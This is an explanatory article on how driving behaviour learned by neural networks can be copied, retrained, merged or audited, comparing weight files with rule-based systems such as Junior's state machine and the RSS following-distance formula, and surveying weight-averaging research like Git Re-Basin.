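# Transferring learned driving behaviour between vehicles: why neural-network weights are hard to combine, extract or audit

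## What does a driving network learn, and what would it mean to pass that on?

A growing number of cars steer, brake and accelerate with the help of an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour is mostly learned from examples rather than written as instructions. The network takes in camera images and other measurements and returns a path for the next few seconds. What it learns is stored in a long list of numbers called weights. Carmakers, robotaxi operators and regulators all have reasons to want this learned behaviour transferred to a second car, to a cheaper car with a weaker computer, to another country, or into a form that an inspector can read. Some of these transfers are as easy as copying a file, while others are still research problems.

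### From a camera image to a planned path

A camera image reaches the car's computer as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many small calculators called units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight of its own, adds up the results, adds one more constant, and passes the sum on if it is positive:

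h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

For example, a unit with inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of zero computes a sum of 0.8 and passes it on. If the second weight is −6 instead, the sum is −0.2, so the unit passes on zero. The constants count as weights too. Units between the input and the final output are called hidden units, and their values feed later layers but are not part of the network's output. Real driving networks also use more complex kinds of layer, but the weights play the same role in all of them.

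The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, has published a model small enough to analyse on paper. In *AutoE2E*, the foundation's Robotaxi Working Group (2026) counts 79,906,522 weights. The model receives pictures from six cameras at eight moments over the last 3.5 seconds, plus one sharper picture from the front. With three colour values per pixel, these pictures amount to about 41 million numbers. The model also receives a drawn map, the chosen route and a record of the car's recent motion. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that the London company Wayve's model also has to process tens of millions of numbers, ten times a second.

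AutoE2E's early layers turn each picture into visual patterns. Later layers place these patterns on a bird's-eye grid of 60,000 cells, 180 metres long and 120 metres wide. Further layers add the map and the route. A planner then gives an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. The network thus reduces 41 million input numbers to 128, which simple geometry turns into a path on the road.

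Running a network like this with its weights fixed is called inference. The Technical University of Munich retrained AutoE2E on data from its own car and measured 101 milliseconds for one pass on a workstation graphics card.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights. The computer shows the network a recorded moment of driving, lets it plan a path, and compares that path with the one the human driver took. The size of the mismatch is the loss, L. Calculus then gives, for every weight w that training may change, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the computer moves the weight a small step the other way:

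w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The step size η, called the learning rate, is 0.0001 in AutoE2E's first stage. Practical training programs refine this rule and repeat it over many thousands of recorded moments.

This procedure does not assign a particular function to any weight. AutoE2E's loss measures how far the planned positions are from the driven ones and how well the network can redraw the route it received. It contains no term for pedestrians or red lights. If the network learns to brake for a pedestrian, it does so because the recorded drivers did and some arrangement of the weights reproduced their behaviour. Any other arrangement with the same outputs would have scored equally well. This causes most of the difficulty in moving driving skill between networks.

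The published weight counts also show how little of a driving network may come from the driving data at hand.

| Part of AutoE2E | Weights (millions) | Changed in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Picture analysis (backbone and feature pyramid) | 26.8 | no |
| Bird's-eye grid and its encoder | 20.3 | no |
| Combination of the eight moments | 30.8 | no |
| Map and route encoders | 0.25 | yes |
| Fusion of map and route with the camera view | 0.35 | yes |
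| Planner | 0.84 | yes |
| Smaller parts | 0.6 | mostly no |

Training changed only 1,448,582 of AutoE2E's weights, or 1.8 percent. Nearly all the others belong to the camera pathway, which the working group copied unchanged from BEVFormer v2, a published vision network. AutoE2E is therefore itself an example of transfer by copying. The working group did not separately test how well the copied part suits its new cameras.

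Fine-tuning means further training of an already trained network on new data, usually with smaller steps. The working group first trained AutoE2E on nuPlan, a large driving dataset from several cities, then fine-tuned it on 38,847 samples from KITScenes, a German dataset, at a learning rate of 0.00003. On German scenes not used in either stage, the average gap between the planned and the driven position five seconds ahead shrank from 6.39 to 5.56 metres. The gain was less clear on a second set of German scenes, where the model had no map or route. The fine-tuned version did slightly worse there than the original at two and three seconds ahead.

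Commercial developers work in the same two steps. Alex Persin of Wayve, quoted by Microsoft, compares the first step to the 16 or 17 years in which a person develops spatial awareness and coordination, and the second to about 40 hours of driving lessons. According to Wayve's own figure, reported by James (2025) in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*, its model performed almost as well on American roads as on British ones after 500 hours of American data.

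### Two ways to test a driving network

The distances given two paragraphs ago come from an open-loop test. The network plans a path for a recorded moment, and the computer measures how far that path is from the one the human driver took. The plan does not change the recording. In a closed-loop test the network's actions take effect, so if it steers left, the next picture shows the road from further left. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, considers open-loop simulation insufficient. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares such simulation to stepping into a video replay, in which the surrounding traffic moves but does not respond.

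AutoE2E shows how far open-loop and closed-loop results can diverge. In the open-loop comparison, the fine-tuned version had the lowest errors of the eight models tested at one and two seconds, ahead of models with billions of weights. When the working group tested the earlier, nuPlan-trained version in a closed-loop simulator, it hit nothing, but it left the road in four of five scenes within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control.

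*AutoE2E* traces the failure to one input, the record of how fast the car has been turning. In the training recordings, a human driver produced that record, and continuing the current turn was usually a good guess. In closed loop, the record comes from the network's own steering. A slight turn enters the history, the network continues it, and the car drifts off. When the working group replayed the recorded scenes with the turning history set to zero, the plans stayed within about two degrees of straight. This makes the diagnosis plausible, but the group had not yet tested the change in closed loop. The evidence covers only five scenes and one early research model, but it is a good reason to ask for closed-loop results before believing that a skill has survived a transfer.

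### One network or a chain of modules

AutoE2E is an end-to-end driving model, in which one network turns camera images into control commands. Strictly, "end-to-end" means that developers train the whole network together. The published version of AutoE2E does not meet this definition because its camera part stayed fixed during training.

The older design is a modular pipeline. A perception module finds the cars, people and lanes. A prediction module estimates where the others will move, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, credit this design with being easier to interpret and engineer. But errors build up from one module to the next, and improving each module separately need not improve the driving. A modular car may still contain many neural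 networks, for instance one for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. It is modular because people decided what information passes between them.

Many recent research systems lie in between. In these systems, which Xu and colleagues call modular end-to-end, the network has recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning, and training adjusts them all together toward a shared objective.

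Tesla and Wayve are the companies closest to a pure end-to-end design. Tesla replaced hand-coded commands with a network for highway driving at the end of September 2024, according to Hetzner (2025) in *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving*. It had made the same change for city driving earlier that year. Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed the design in a post after a 2025 conference, writing that the training signal runs from the controls all the way back to the sensors (Teslarati, *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*). Wayve licenses its model to carmakers and, according to IoT Insider, has begun supervised rides through Uber in London with an end-to-end system.

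Waymo rejects both labels. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model whose parts exchange learned internal values. The training signal can flow through the whole model, so by the strict definition this is end-to-end training too. Waymo's description differs from Tesla's in that the model also produces readable intermediate results, such as objects and the layout of the road, and a separate layer in the car checks every proposed path. Both features matter a good deal to anyone who has to find out what the network has learned.

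### Do cars learn while customers drive them?

Fortune's *How Tesla Autopilot Learns* (2015) quotes Elon Musk as saying of Tesla's cars, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." The companies' later descriptions point away from the arrangement this remark suggests, in which a car improves its own network while driving and then sends the improvement to the others.

At Waymo, software flags weak driving in the fleet's records. Engineers retrain the models on the relevant data and test the result in simulation, and Waymo deploys the improved version only after it passes the company's safety review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) applies the same kind of analysis that the company used for its first launch to safety-relevant software updates. The update then goes to the whole fleet, "as if a driving lesson for one teaches the whole fleet" (Waymo, 2023). Tesla selects training examples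 from recordings supplied by its cars. Comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance system openpilot, also trains a new driving model centrally and ships it as a numbered software release, as its announcement of *openpilot 0.11* shows.

All of these statements describe the network learning on the company's computers, with new weights released afterwards. The natural reading is that the weights in a customer's car stay fixed between software updates, although none of the statements uses the word "frozen". Some driver-assistance software does estimate a few quantities while the car is moving, such as the camera's angle, but those estimates describe the particular car and don't change the network's weights.

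Vehicle regulation also tends to discourage cars from changing their own weights. The United Nations working party on automated vehicles has discussed learning systems for several years, and the website GlobalAutoRegs publishes extracts from its session reports. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the carmakers' association OICA supports the view that a new version of AI software needs approval if the car's type approval depends on it. In another GlobalAutoRegs extract, France's expert welcomed the principle that makers should validate software and then freeze it. A car that rewrote its own weights every night would fit badly into such a system. The working party has treated continuous learning in a single vehicle, rather than a whole fleet, as an open regulatory issue.

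### What an exact copy carries over

Because the weights are fixed, the simplest way to transfer what a network has learned is to copy them. AutoE2E's weights fill about 320 megabytes at four bytes per number. If that file is copied to a second car with the same software, computer and sensors, the second network will compute the same path from the same input, because it does the same arithmetic with the same numbers. The copy keeps all the original's skills, including any that nobody knew it had, and all its faults. For example, every copy of the nuPlan-trained AutoE2E tends to continue its own turns.

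Copying works only for the whole file and a matching car. Suppose one network has trained on Norwegian winters and another on the trams of Lisbon. Copying one file over the other erases what the second network had learned, so a car that needs both skills gets only one. Nor can engineers copy the tram skill alone, because the file has no separate entry for it. The receiving car may also differ from the sending one. In January 2025, as Hetzner noted, Tesla's latest software ran only on cars with its newer computer, and owners of cars with the older one had to wait. Copying doesn't help an inspector either, because someone can copy 80 million numbers perfectly without understanding what any of them do.

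Engineers have four routes for passing on what a network has learned:

- They can copy the complete weight file.
- They can pool the recordings of many cars and train a network again on all of them.
- They can combine the weights of two or more networks into one set by arithmetic.
- They can train one network to imitate the outputs of another, which is known as distillation.

Waymo's published accounts describe three of these in sequence. The company retrains large models on recordings from the fleet, trains smaller models that fit in a car to imitate the large ones, and copies the finished software to every vehicle. The accounts don't mention combining the weights of separately trained networks.

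## How does rule-based driving software store and share a behaviour?

Programmers write rule-based driving software with separate entries for things such as trams and stop signs, which AutoE2E's file of 80 million weights lacks. They write a behaviour as a condition to check, a formula to compute or a numerical threshold at which the car's response changes. A programmer can find the passage, read it and send it to someone else.

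### A stop sign in a state machine

In November 2007 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars through the streets of a former air base in California. The eleven finalists had to obey the state's traffic code while sharing the roads with each other and with human drivers. Stanford University's car, Junior, finished second.

A finite state machine switched Junior between its driving modes. A finite state machine has a fixed list of states, only one of which is active at a time, and written conditions for moving between them. Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues (2008) list 13 states in *Junior*, including FORWARD_DRIVE, STOP_SIGN_WAIT, CROSS_INTERSECTION and UTURN_DRIVE.

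At an American all-way stop, cars proceed in the order they arrived. Junior's software handled this by marking a "critical zone" near each stop sign, computed from the map before the drive. If another car was in one of these zones when Junior arrived, Junior waited until the zone cleared or a time limit ran out. The CROSS_INTERSECTION state then covered the drive to the far side. Another state, STOP_FOR_CHEATERS, made Junior wait for a car that moved out of turn. For merging into traffic, the software measured an approaching car's speed and distance and used a threshold test on them to mark the zone as busy or free. One program on Junior's computers only supplied the other programs with their parameters, the adjustable numbers in such rules.

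To give another car Junior's way of dealing with queue-jumpers, a programmer would copy that one state and the conditions for entering and leaving it. The receiving car would need whatever those conditions refer to, such as a map with stop signs and a way to detect other vehicles. It would not necessarily need the same lasers, because the tracking program could work with any of Junior's different laser scanners. The program first converted their readings into a common format, the distance to the nearest obstacle in each direction. The team had already reused the overall software design of Stanley, its winning car in DARPA's 2005 desert race.

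Like Stanford, the California Institute of Technology used a state machine in its entry, Alice. According to *Situational reasoning for road driving in an urban environment*, the state machine worked out the car's current situation in order to apply the right traffic rules.

### Moving a rule by changing one number

A formula is even easier to transfer than a state. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. All three worked at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, and wanted the industry and regulators to adopt a model of this kind. RSS starts from five common-sense rules, and the first is not to hit anyone from behind.

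To turn this rule into a distance, the paper assumes a bad case. Two cars follow each other in one lane. The lead car brakes hard. The car behind takes a moment to respond, accelerates during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. The smallest safe gap is the one that just prevents a collision:

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

| Symbol | Meaning | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
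| v | speed of the vehicle behind | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| u | speed of the lead car | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| ρ | response time of the vehicle behind | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| a | its strongest acceleration during that time | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| b | the braking it will at least apply afterwards | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| B | the hardest braking it expects from the lead car | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| d | smallest safe gap | 40.4 m | 58.8 m |

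The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts braking. The third is its braking distance from the slightly higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the lead car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the lead car moves forward before it stops. For a car at 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the result is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

Suppose a carmaker wants the same behaviour in a van that can be relied on to brake at only 3 m/s². An engineer changes b from 4 to 3, which increases the third term from 55.1 to 73.5 metres and makes the safe gap 58.8 metres. Nobody has to collect driving data or train anything.

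RSS also prescribes what to do when the gap becomes too small. During the response time the vehicle may accelerate at no more than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a vehicle that follows this rule never hits the car ahead, as long as the lead car never brakes harder than B and never reverses. Before any collision, there must be a moment when the gap first becomes unsafe. At that moment the gap still equals d, which is defined to be just enough for the prescribed response. The vehicle therefore either regains a safe gap or stops in time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. The proof leaves the parameters as variables, so it covers both the van and the car.

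### Comparing, testing, tracing and proving

Programmers keep successive versions of their code and use a program to list what changed between them. For the van, this list would contain one line, in which 4 has become 3. A similar list for AutoE2E before and after training would contain about 1.4 million changed numbers, without showing which of them affect braking.

A programmer can also test the distance formula without a car. Given the values in the table, the function must return 40.4 and 58.8. If the vehicle behind is travelling at 5 m/s and the lead car at 20 m/s, the sum inside the brackets is −17.75, so the function must return zero rather than a negative distance. A few dozen such cases run in well under a second, and if one fails, the programmer knows which short piece of code to check.

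An inspector who wonders why the van keeps a distance of 58.8 metres can trace the number back to the formula, then to the definition of a safe gap, and finally to the rule against hitting anyone from behind. The inspector can also start from a requirement and find the lines of code meant to fulfil it.

Mathematical proof can establish more than testing, but only if someone first writes the rules in a suitable form. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticises RSS because the original paper describes the cars' motion in equations but does not state the rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences mechanically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) did part of that work by expressing RSS in a form that KeYmaera X, a program for proving statements about moving systems, can handle. It proves that no collision occurs in the lengthwise direction, then translates the model into Python code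 in a way that preserves the proof. If code translated from an unproved version leads to a collision in simulation, the collision indicates a fault in the formal model as well. Unusually, the safety guarantee transfers along with the behaviour, but it holds only if the model's assumptions about the other cars are correct.

Once a rule exists as code, other companies can adopt it without repeating the work. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the RSS model, cites a library for RSS in the programming language C++ and a separate study that calibrated the model's parameters on recordings of everyday driving.

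### Switching off the rolling stop

A written behaviour can also be removed. Tesla did this in 2022 with a function in Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, which requires the driver to keep watching the road. The function was called "rolling stop", and it let the car pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator, gives seven conditions:

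- the driver has enabled the function in the settings;
- the car is approaching an all-way stop;
- it is travelling below 5.6 mph;
- it detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection;
- it detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there;
- visibility is sufficient;
- every road entering the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. The report describes the function as seven conditions joined by "and", much as a programmer would write it, though it contains no code. Some of these conditions rely on perception, which may use neural networks, but the decision to roll was explicit enough for Tesla and the regulator to discuss its operating limits.

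Tesla had introduced the function in a software release of 20 October 2020. After meeting NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022, the company decided on 20 January to disable it. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla knew of no related crash or injury. It planned to send out the remedy, software version 2021.44.30.15, over the air from early February. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* gives owners the same account. According to the report, later versions would keep the function disabled.

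However, deleting a permission does not guarantee that the car will stop doing what it allowed. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta because the software could act unsafely around intersections, and the regulator's examples included failing to come to a complete stop (Fortune, 2023). A car with no rolling-stop function can still roll through a stop sign, for instance because it detects the sign too late.

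### Where written rules fail

Most of the trouble with written rules comes from their number and the range of situations they have to cover. Even the following-distance formula depends on a guess about how hard the lead car will brake. If that car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the car behind needs 5 metres more than it has. Raising B, the assumed braking rate, makes this less likely but lengthens the gap. With an infinite B, the required gap is 65.4 metres, the same as for a stationary lead car, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the value, and note that the parameters may differ between human and robotic drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads. Changing one number for the van is therefore easy only after somebody has worked out the right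 value.

Stanford's team lowered the distance thresholds for merging in its car, Junior, because the car had been too cautious in the qualifying rounds. In the race, Junior turned left in front of a car approaching at 20 mph. The gap was so small that the supervisors paused the other car. The organisers found no breach of the rules, but Montemerlo and colleagues concluded that they had set the thresholds too low for merging at higher speeds.

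Rules can also conflict. The RSS paper considers adding a small, reasonable-sounding rule that a car should speed up a little when someone approaches fast from behind. If the vehicle in front is braking, the car would then have to accelerate and brake at once. The existing rules avoid this because each one only limits how much the car may accelerate, so the software can consider every other vehicle separately and obey the strictest limit. With the added rule, the software could no longer do this, and the simple proof would no longer hold.

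The best-documented example of such interaction is a low-speed collision in the Urban Challenge between MIT's car Talos and Cornell University's Skynet. Fletcher, Teller and colleagues reconstructed it from both cars' logs in *The MIT – Cornell Collision and Why it Happened*. Skynet had stopped and reversed at an intersection because it falsely detected an obstacle, and Talos began to pass it. Talos's software counted an object as moving only above 3 m/s, so when Skynet crept forward at 1.5 m/s, Talos treated it as stationary and cut in front of it. Skynet's planner ignored Talos because Talos was outside the boundary of Skynet's lane.

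MIT had not set the threshold lower because Talos would then have reported too many walls and parked objects as moving. MIT had also tried to recognise cars explicitly, but dropped the idea after Talos briefly lost track of a car at an intersection, registered it as a new arrival and went out of turn. That fix helped cause another fault. A programming error also contributed. A step that smoothed the map between neighbouring lanes had widened Talos's lane by three metres, and without the extra width Talos would have queued instead of passing. Fletcher and colleagues attributed the error to a gap in the tests.

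The investigation also shows the main advantage of written rules, because two university teams could name the threshold, the lane rule and the faulty map step that led to the crash. But although the code was just as readable before the race, nobody had noticed how its parts would interact with another team's car.

Size makes this harder. A reviewer who managed 200 lines an hour would need 1,500 hours to read 300,000 lines once, and reading each line would not show how the lines work together. A new version is not proven safe just because it contains few changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show a fatality rate of one per billion hours from road mileage alone, and that changing a single line of the planning software would restart the count. They use this to argue for proofs instead of mileage.

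Finally, rule-based software has no rule for a situation that nobody foresaw. During the race, DARPA paused one car, Knight Rider, in the right-hand lane so that another, Ben, could pass it. Ben had to move into that lane. Its software had rules for ordinary passing but none for a stopped car in the lane it was about to enter. Ben therefore changed lanes without taking Knight Rider into account, and DARPA had to stop it. Despite its success, Junior could not handle traffic lights, and its team had not tested it with cyclists or pedestrians.

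### Why Tesla replaced its written planner

Tesla's programmers had been adding rules to FSD for years. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports that Musk said during a live-streamed drive in August 2023 that version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of C++ and that version 12 had "basically none of that". The release note for version 12, which Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* reproduces, is more precise. It describes a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, that replaced "over 300k lines of explicit C++ code" for driving on city streets. Both statements come from Tesla and concern driving decisions, not all the software in the car. Musk's remark that there is "no line of code" is too broad if taken literally, since a car needs ordinary code even to run a network.

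The usual explanation for the change is that programmed rules handle unforeseen situations poorly. Inverse wrote that the earlier FSD could get stuck in situations that make sense to a human driver but not to a system following programmed instructions. Musk gave roundabouts as an example. Version 11 had explicit code for them and version 12 had none, yet on the streamed drive the version 12 car waited for two others to pass and then drove on. One successful roundabout is weak evidence of reliability, but it shows the competent behaviour Tesla hoped to get in situations no programmer had written code for.

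Tesla now also presents the difference as a regulatory problem. In *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European approval, the company calls its network's way of choosing a path incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". It requests exemptions from rules including a limit on sideways acceleration and the requirement to stay within the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic is faster. The claim goes too far, because a developer can put a written limit on a learned planner's output. Tesla's more defensible point is that such limits would prevent some manoeuvres the network has learned from people.

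Regulators did not want the learned behaviour at stop signs. During the same drive in 2023, the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy, who was also in the car, said that only 0.5 percent of people actually stop. Notebookcheck describes the figure more precisely as the share of drivers who come to a complete standstill at all stop signs. Musk said Tesla had specially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. Teslarati, drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, reported that American officials were studying whether to allow self-driving cars to copy human habits such as creeping past stop signs.

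All this concerns a single drive in an unreleased version, so it does not show how often later versions roll through stops. NHTSA's FSD investigation, opened in October 2025 and covering 2.9 million cars, concerns red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, as Ott reported in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Even so, the remedies clearly differed. Tesla ended a deliberate rolling stop in 2022 by disabling one function, but with a learned planner it had to train the network to stop fully, which by Tesla's own figures almost none of the drivers the network learned from did consistently.

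## Why can the weights of two networks not simply be averaged?

Two programmers who have written different driving rules can put both sets into one program and test how they interact. The nearest equivalent for two neural networks is arithmetic on their weights, and the simplest method is to average each weight in one network with the weight at the same position in the other. If the networks were trained separately, the averaged network usually does not drive well, even when both originals do. A network with only two hidden units is enough to show why.

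### Two correct networks with a useless average

Network A takes a single number x. Its two hidden units, of the max(0, …) type that engineers call ReLU (rectified linear unit), multiply x by 1 and by −1. The output adds the two values, each with a weight of 1:

A(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

For x = 3 the units give 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they give 0 and 3. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, the number without its sign. Network B has the same hidden weights in the opposite order, so it computes the absolute value too.

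| Network | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average after swapping B's units | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The averaged network outputs zero whatever x is, although neither A nor B has a fault. The first unit responds to positive numbers in A and to negative numbers in B, so its weights cancel when averaged. If a programmer swaps B's two units before averaging, B's weights become identical to A's, and the averaged network gives the same outputs as A and B.

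### Many weight files for one behaviour

The swap works in ordinary layers of any size. A programmer can put a layer's hidden units in any order without changing what the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming weights, constant and outgoing weights. This property is permutation symmetry. In matrix notation, W₁ and b₁ hold the layer's incoming weights and constants, W₂ holds the weights of the next layer, and P is a matrix that reorders a list. The replacements are

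W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ

The last replacement matches the next layer's inputs to the new order of the units. Robert Hecht-Nielsen studied this symmetry as early as 1990, according to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026).

The units in a layer of 512 can be arranged in 512! orders, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives 10³⁴⁹⁸ orders for a small network with three such layers and 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ for ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, compared with an estimated 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe. All these orders give the same loss, so the one a network ends up with depends on the random numbers at the start of training, and two separately trained networks will practically never end up with the same one.

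ReLU units also have a rescaling symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Network C, with hidden weights 10 and −10 and output weights 0.1 and 0.1, computes the absolute value just as A does, and its units are in the same order as A's. But the average of A and C has hidden weights of 5.5 and −5.5 and output weights of 0.55, so for x = 3 it returns about 9.1 instead of 3. Since c can be any positive number, every network with ReLU units has infinitely many equivalent weight files.

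### The barrier between two networks

To measure how badly averaging fails, researchers test mixtures of the two networks in different proportions. Let Θ_A and Θ_B be the complete lists of weights and λ a number between 0 and 1. The mixture (1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B is network A at λ = 0, network B at λ = 1 and the plain average at λ = ½. These mixtures form a straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the greatest rise in loss along that line:

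barrier = max over λ of [ L((1 − λ)Θ_A + λΘ_B) ] − ½ [ L(Θ_A) + L(Θ_B) ]

This version assumes that the two networks have about the same loss. If they don't, researchers subtract (1 − λ)L(Θ_A) + λL(Θ_B) at each point instead.

For the two-unit networks A and B, the mixture computes |1 − 2λ| times the correct answer. Suppose the loss is the average squared error for values of x spread evenly between −1 and 1. The loss is zero at A and at B, 0.08 a quarter of the way between them, and 0.33 in the middle, which is the height of the barrier. Swapping B's two units removes the barrier.

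When the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the two networks linearly mode connected. A mode here is a set of weights at which training has settled. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), networks typically lack this connection in their raw weights but often have it after researchers account for the symmetries.

### Git Re-Basin and the search for matching units

*Git Re-Basin* made this idea practical for networks of moderate size. It built on a conjecture that Entezari and colleagues published in 2021. If the loss is the height of a landscape and the weights are the position on it, a well-trained network lies in a low basin. The conjecture was that most networks produced by ordinary training lie in the same basin once their units are suitably reordered. The many basins would then be copies of one another.

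Testing this requires a suitable order, and nobody can try 10¹¹⁶⁶ of them. Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods for finding one:

- **Activation matching** runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond to the same examples. The program can solve each layer separately with a standard algorithm.
- **Weight matching** compares only the weights and needs no data. It looks for the order that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's.
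- **Straight-through estimation** repeatedly tests the averaged network on data and adjusts the order to reduce its loss. It gave the best results but took far more computing.

Weight matching is difficult because the best order for one layer depends on the orders chosen for the neighbouring layers. The researchers proved that the exact problem is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a practical time. Their program therefore fixes all layers but one, finds the best order for that layer, moves on to another, and repeats until nothing changes. The program took 3 seconds for the small three-layer network and 33 seconds for ResNet50.

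On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, weight matching removed it between two ResNet20 networks, but only when every layer was 32 times as wide as usual. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, matching two ResNet50 networks reduced the barrier by 67 percent, and the averaged network classified 51.01 percent of the images correctly. An earlier matching method reached 1.38 percent, hardly better than averaging without matching.

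The researchers also listed cases in which their methods fail, including narrow networks, networks early in training and some unsuitable learning rates. ConvNeXt, a newer design for image networks, has unusually few permutation symmetries for the methods to use. Batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales internal values using statistics from the training data, also complicates averaging. Those statistics no longer fit the averaged network, so engineers have to recompute them.

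Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that no reordering of units can align. Both perfectly classify whether a point lies in the upper left quarter of a square. One tests the point's height in its first layer and its left-right position in its second, while the other does the tests in the opposite order. The units that do the same job are therefore in different layers, and permutation only moves units within a layer. The example is artificial, but it shows that the single-basin idea cannot hold for every possible set of weights. If it holds at all, that is because of the kind of solution training tends to find.

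### Larger and wider networks since 2025

Weight matching has not carried over well to transformers, the type of network behind current language models and many vision models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) measured the barrier between pairs of independently trained networks with identical architectures. The first two columns below are for image classifiers, and the last two are for language models with 160 million and one billion weights.

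| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 6.57 | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Earlier learned matching | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Li and Shen's method | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

One reason is that transformers have more symmetries than reordering. Their layers pass along a shared list of numbers, and a programmer can rotate the coordinate axes of that list without changing the output if every layer that reads it rotates them back. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) sets out a hierarchy of such changes, from reordering, through weighted mixtures of units, to rotations and other reversible transformations. Li and Shen start from weight matching, then use training data to adjust the rotations and similar transformations in both networks to lower the loss along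 the line between them.

After this alignment, every tested mixture of the two ViT-Large networks classified more than 69 percent of ImageNet images correctly, much better than the older results. But the alignment is itself a form of training, and its results varied between models. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia pair with 6.9 billion weights but was significantly higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of similar size. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights or the details of training may explain the difference.

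Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) questioned whether networks need reordering at all. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, they averaged pairs of very wide networks without reordering them. For ResNet-20 at 32 times its normal width, the averaged network was 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals, compared with 5.1 points with weight matching. For VGG-11, another image network, at 16 times its normal width, accuracy fell by 1.3 points without matching and 7.0 points with it.

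The absolute-value example helps to explain this surprising result. Suppose A and B each have four hidden units, but A uses only units 1 and 2, B uses only units 3 and 4, and all the unused weights are zero. In the average, A's half and B's half still work without disturbing each other. The output has the right shape, but it is ½|x| rather than |x| because averaging has halved the weights in both layers. Something similar happens in very wide networks. Ito and colleagues found that only a small share of the units in such networks is strongly active, and that two networks' active units overlap little. The averaged network then behaves much like an ensemble, in which both networks run separately and a program combines their outputs.

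A smaller output does little harm in a classifier, because the class with the highest score stays the same and the researchers correct the network's confidence with a single multiplier. A planner such as AutoE2E outputs accelerations and curvatures, so halving its output would make the car turn too gently for a bend. Engineers would have to restore the correct scale before such a network could drive.

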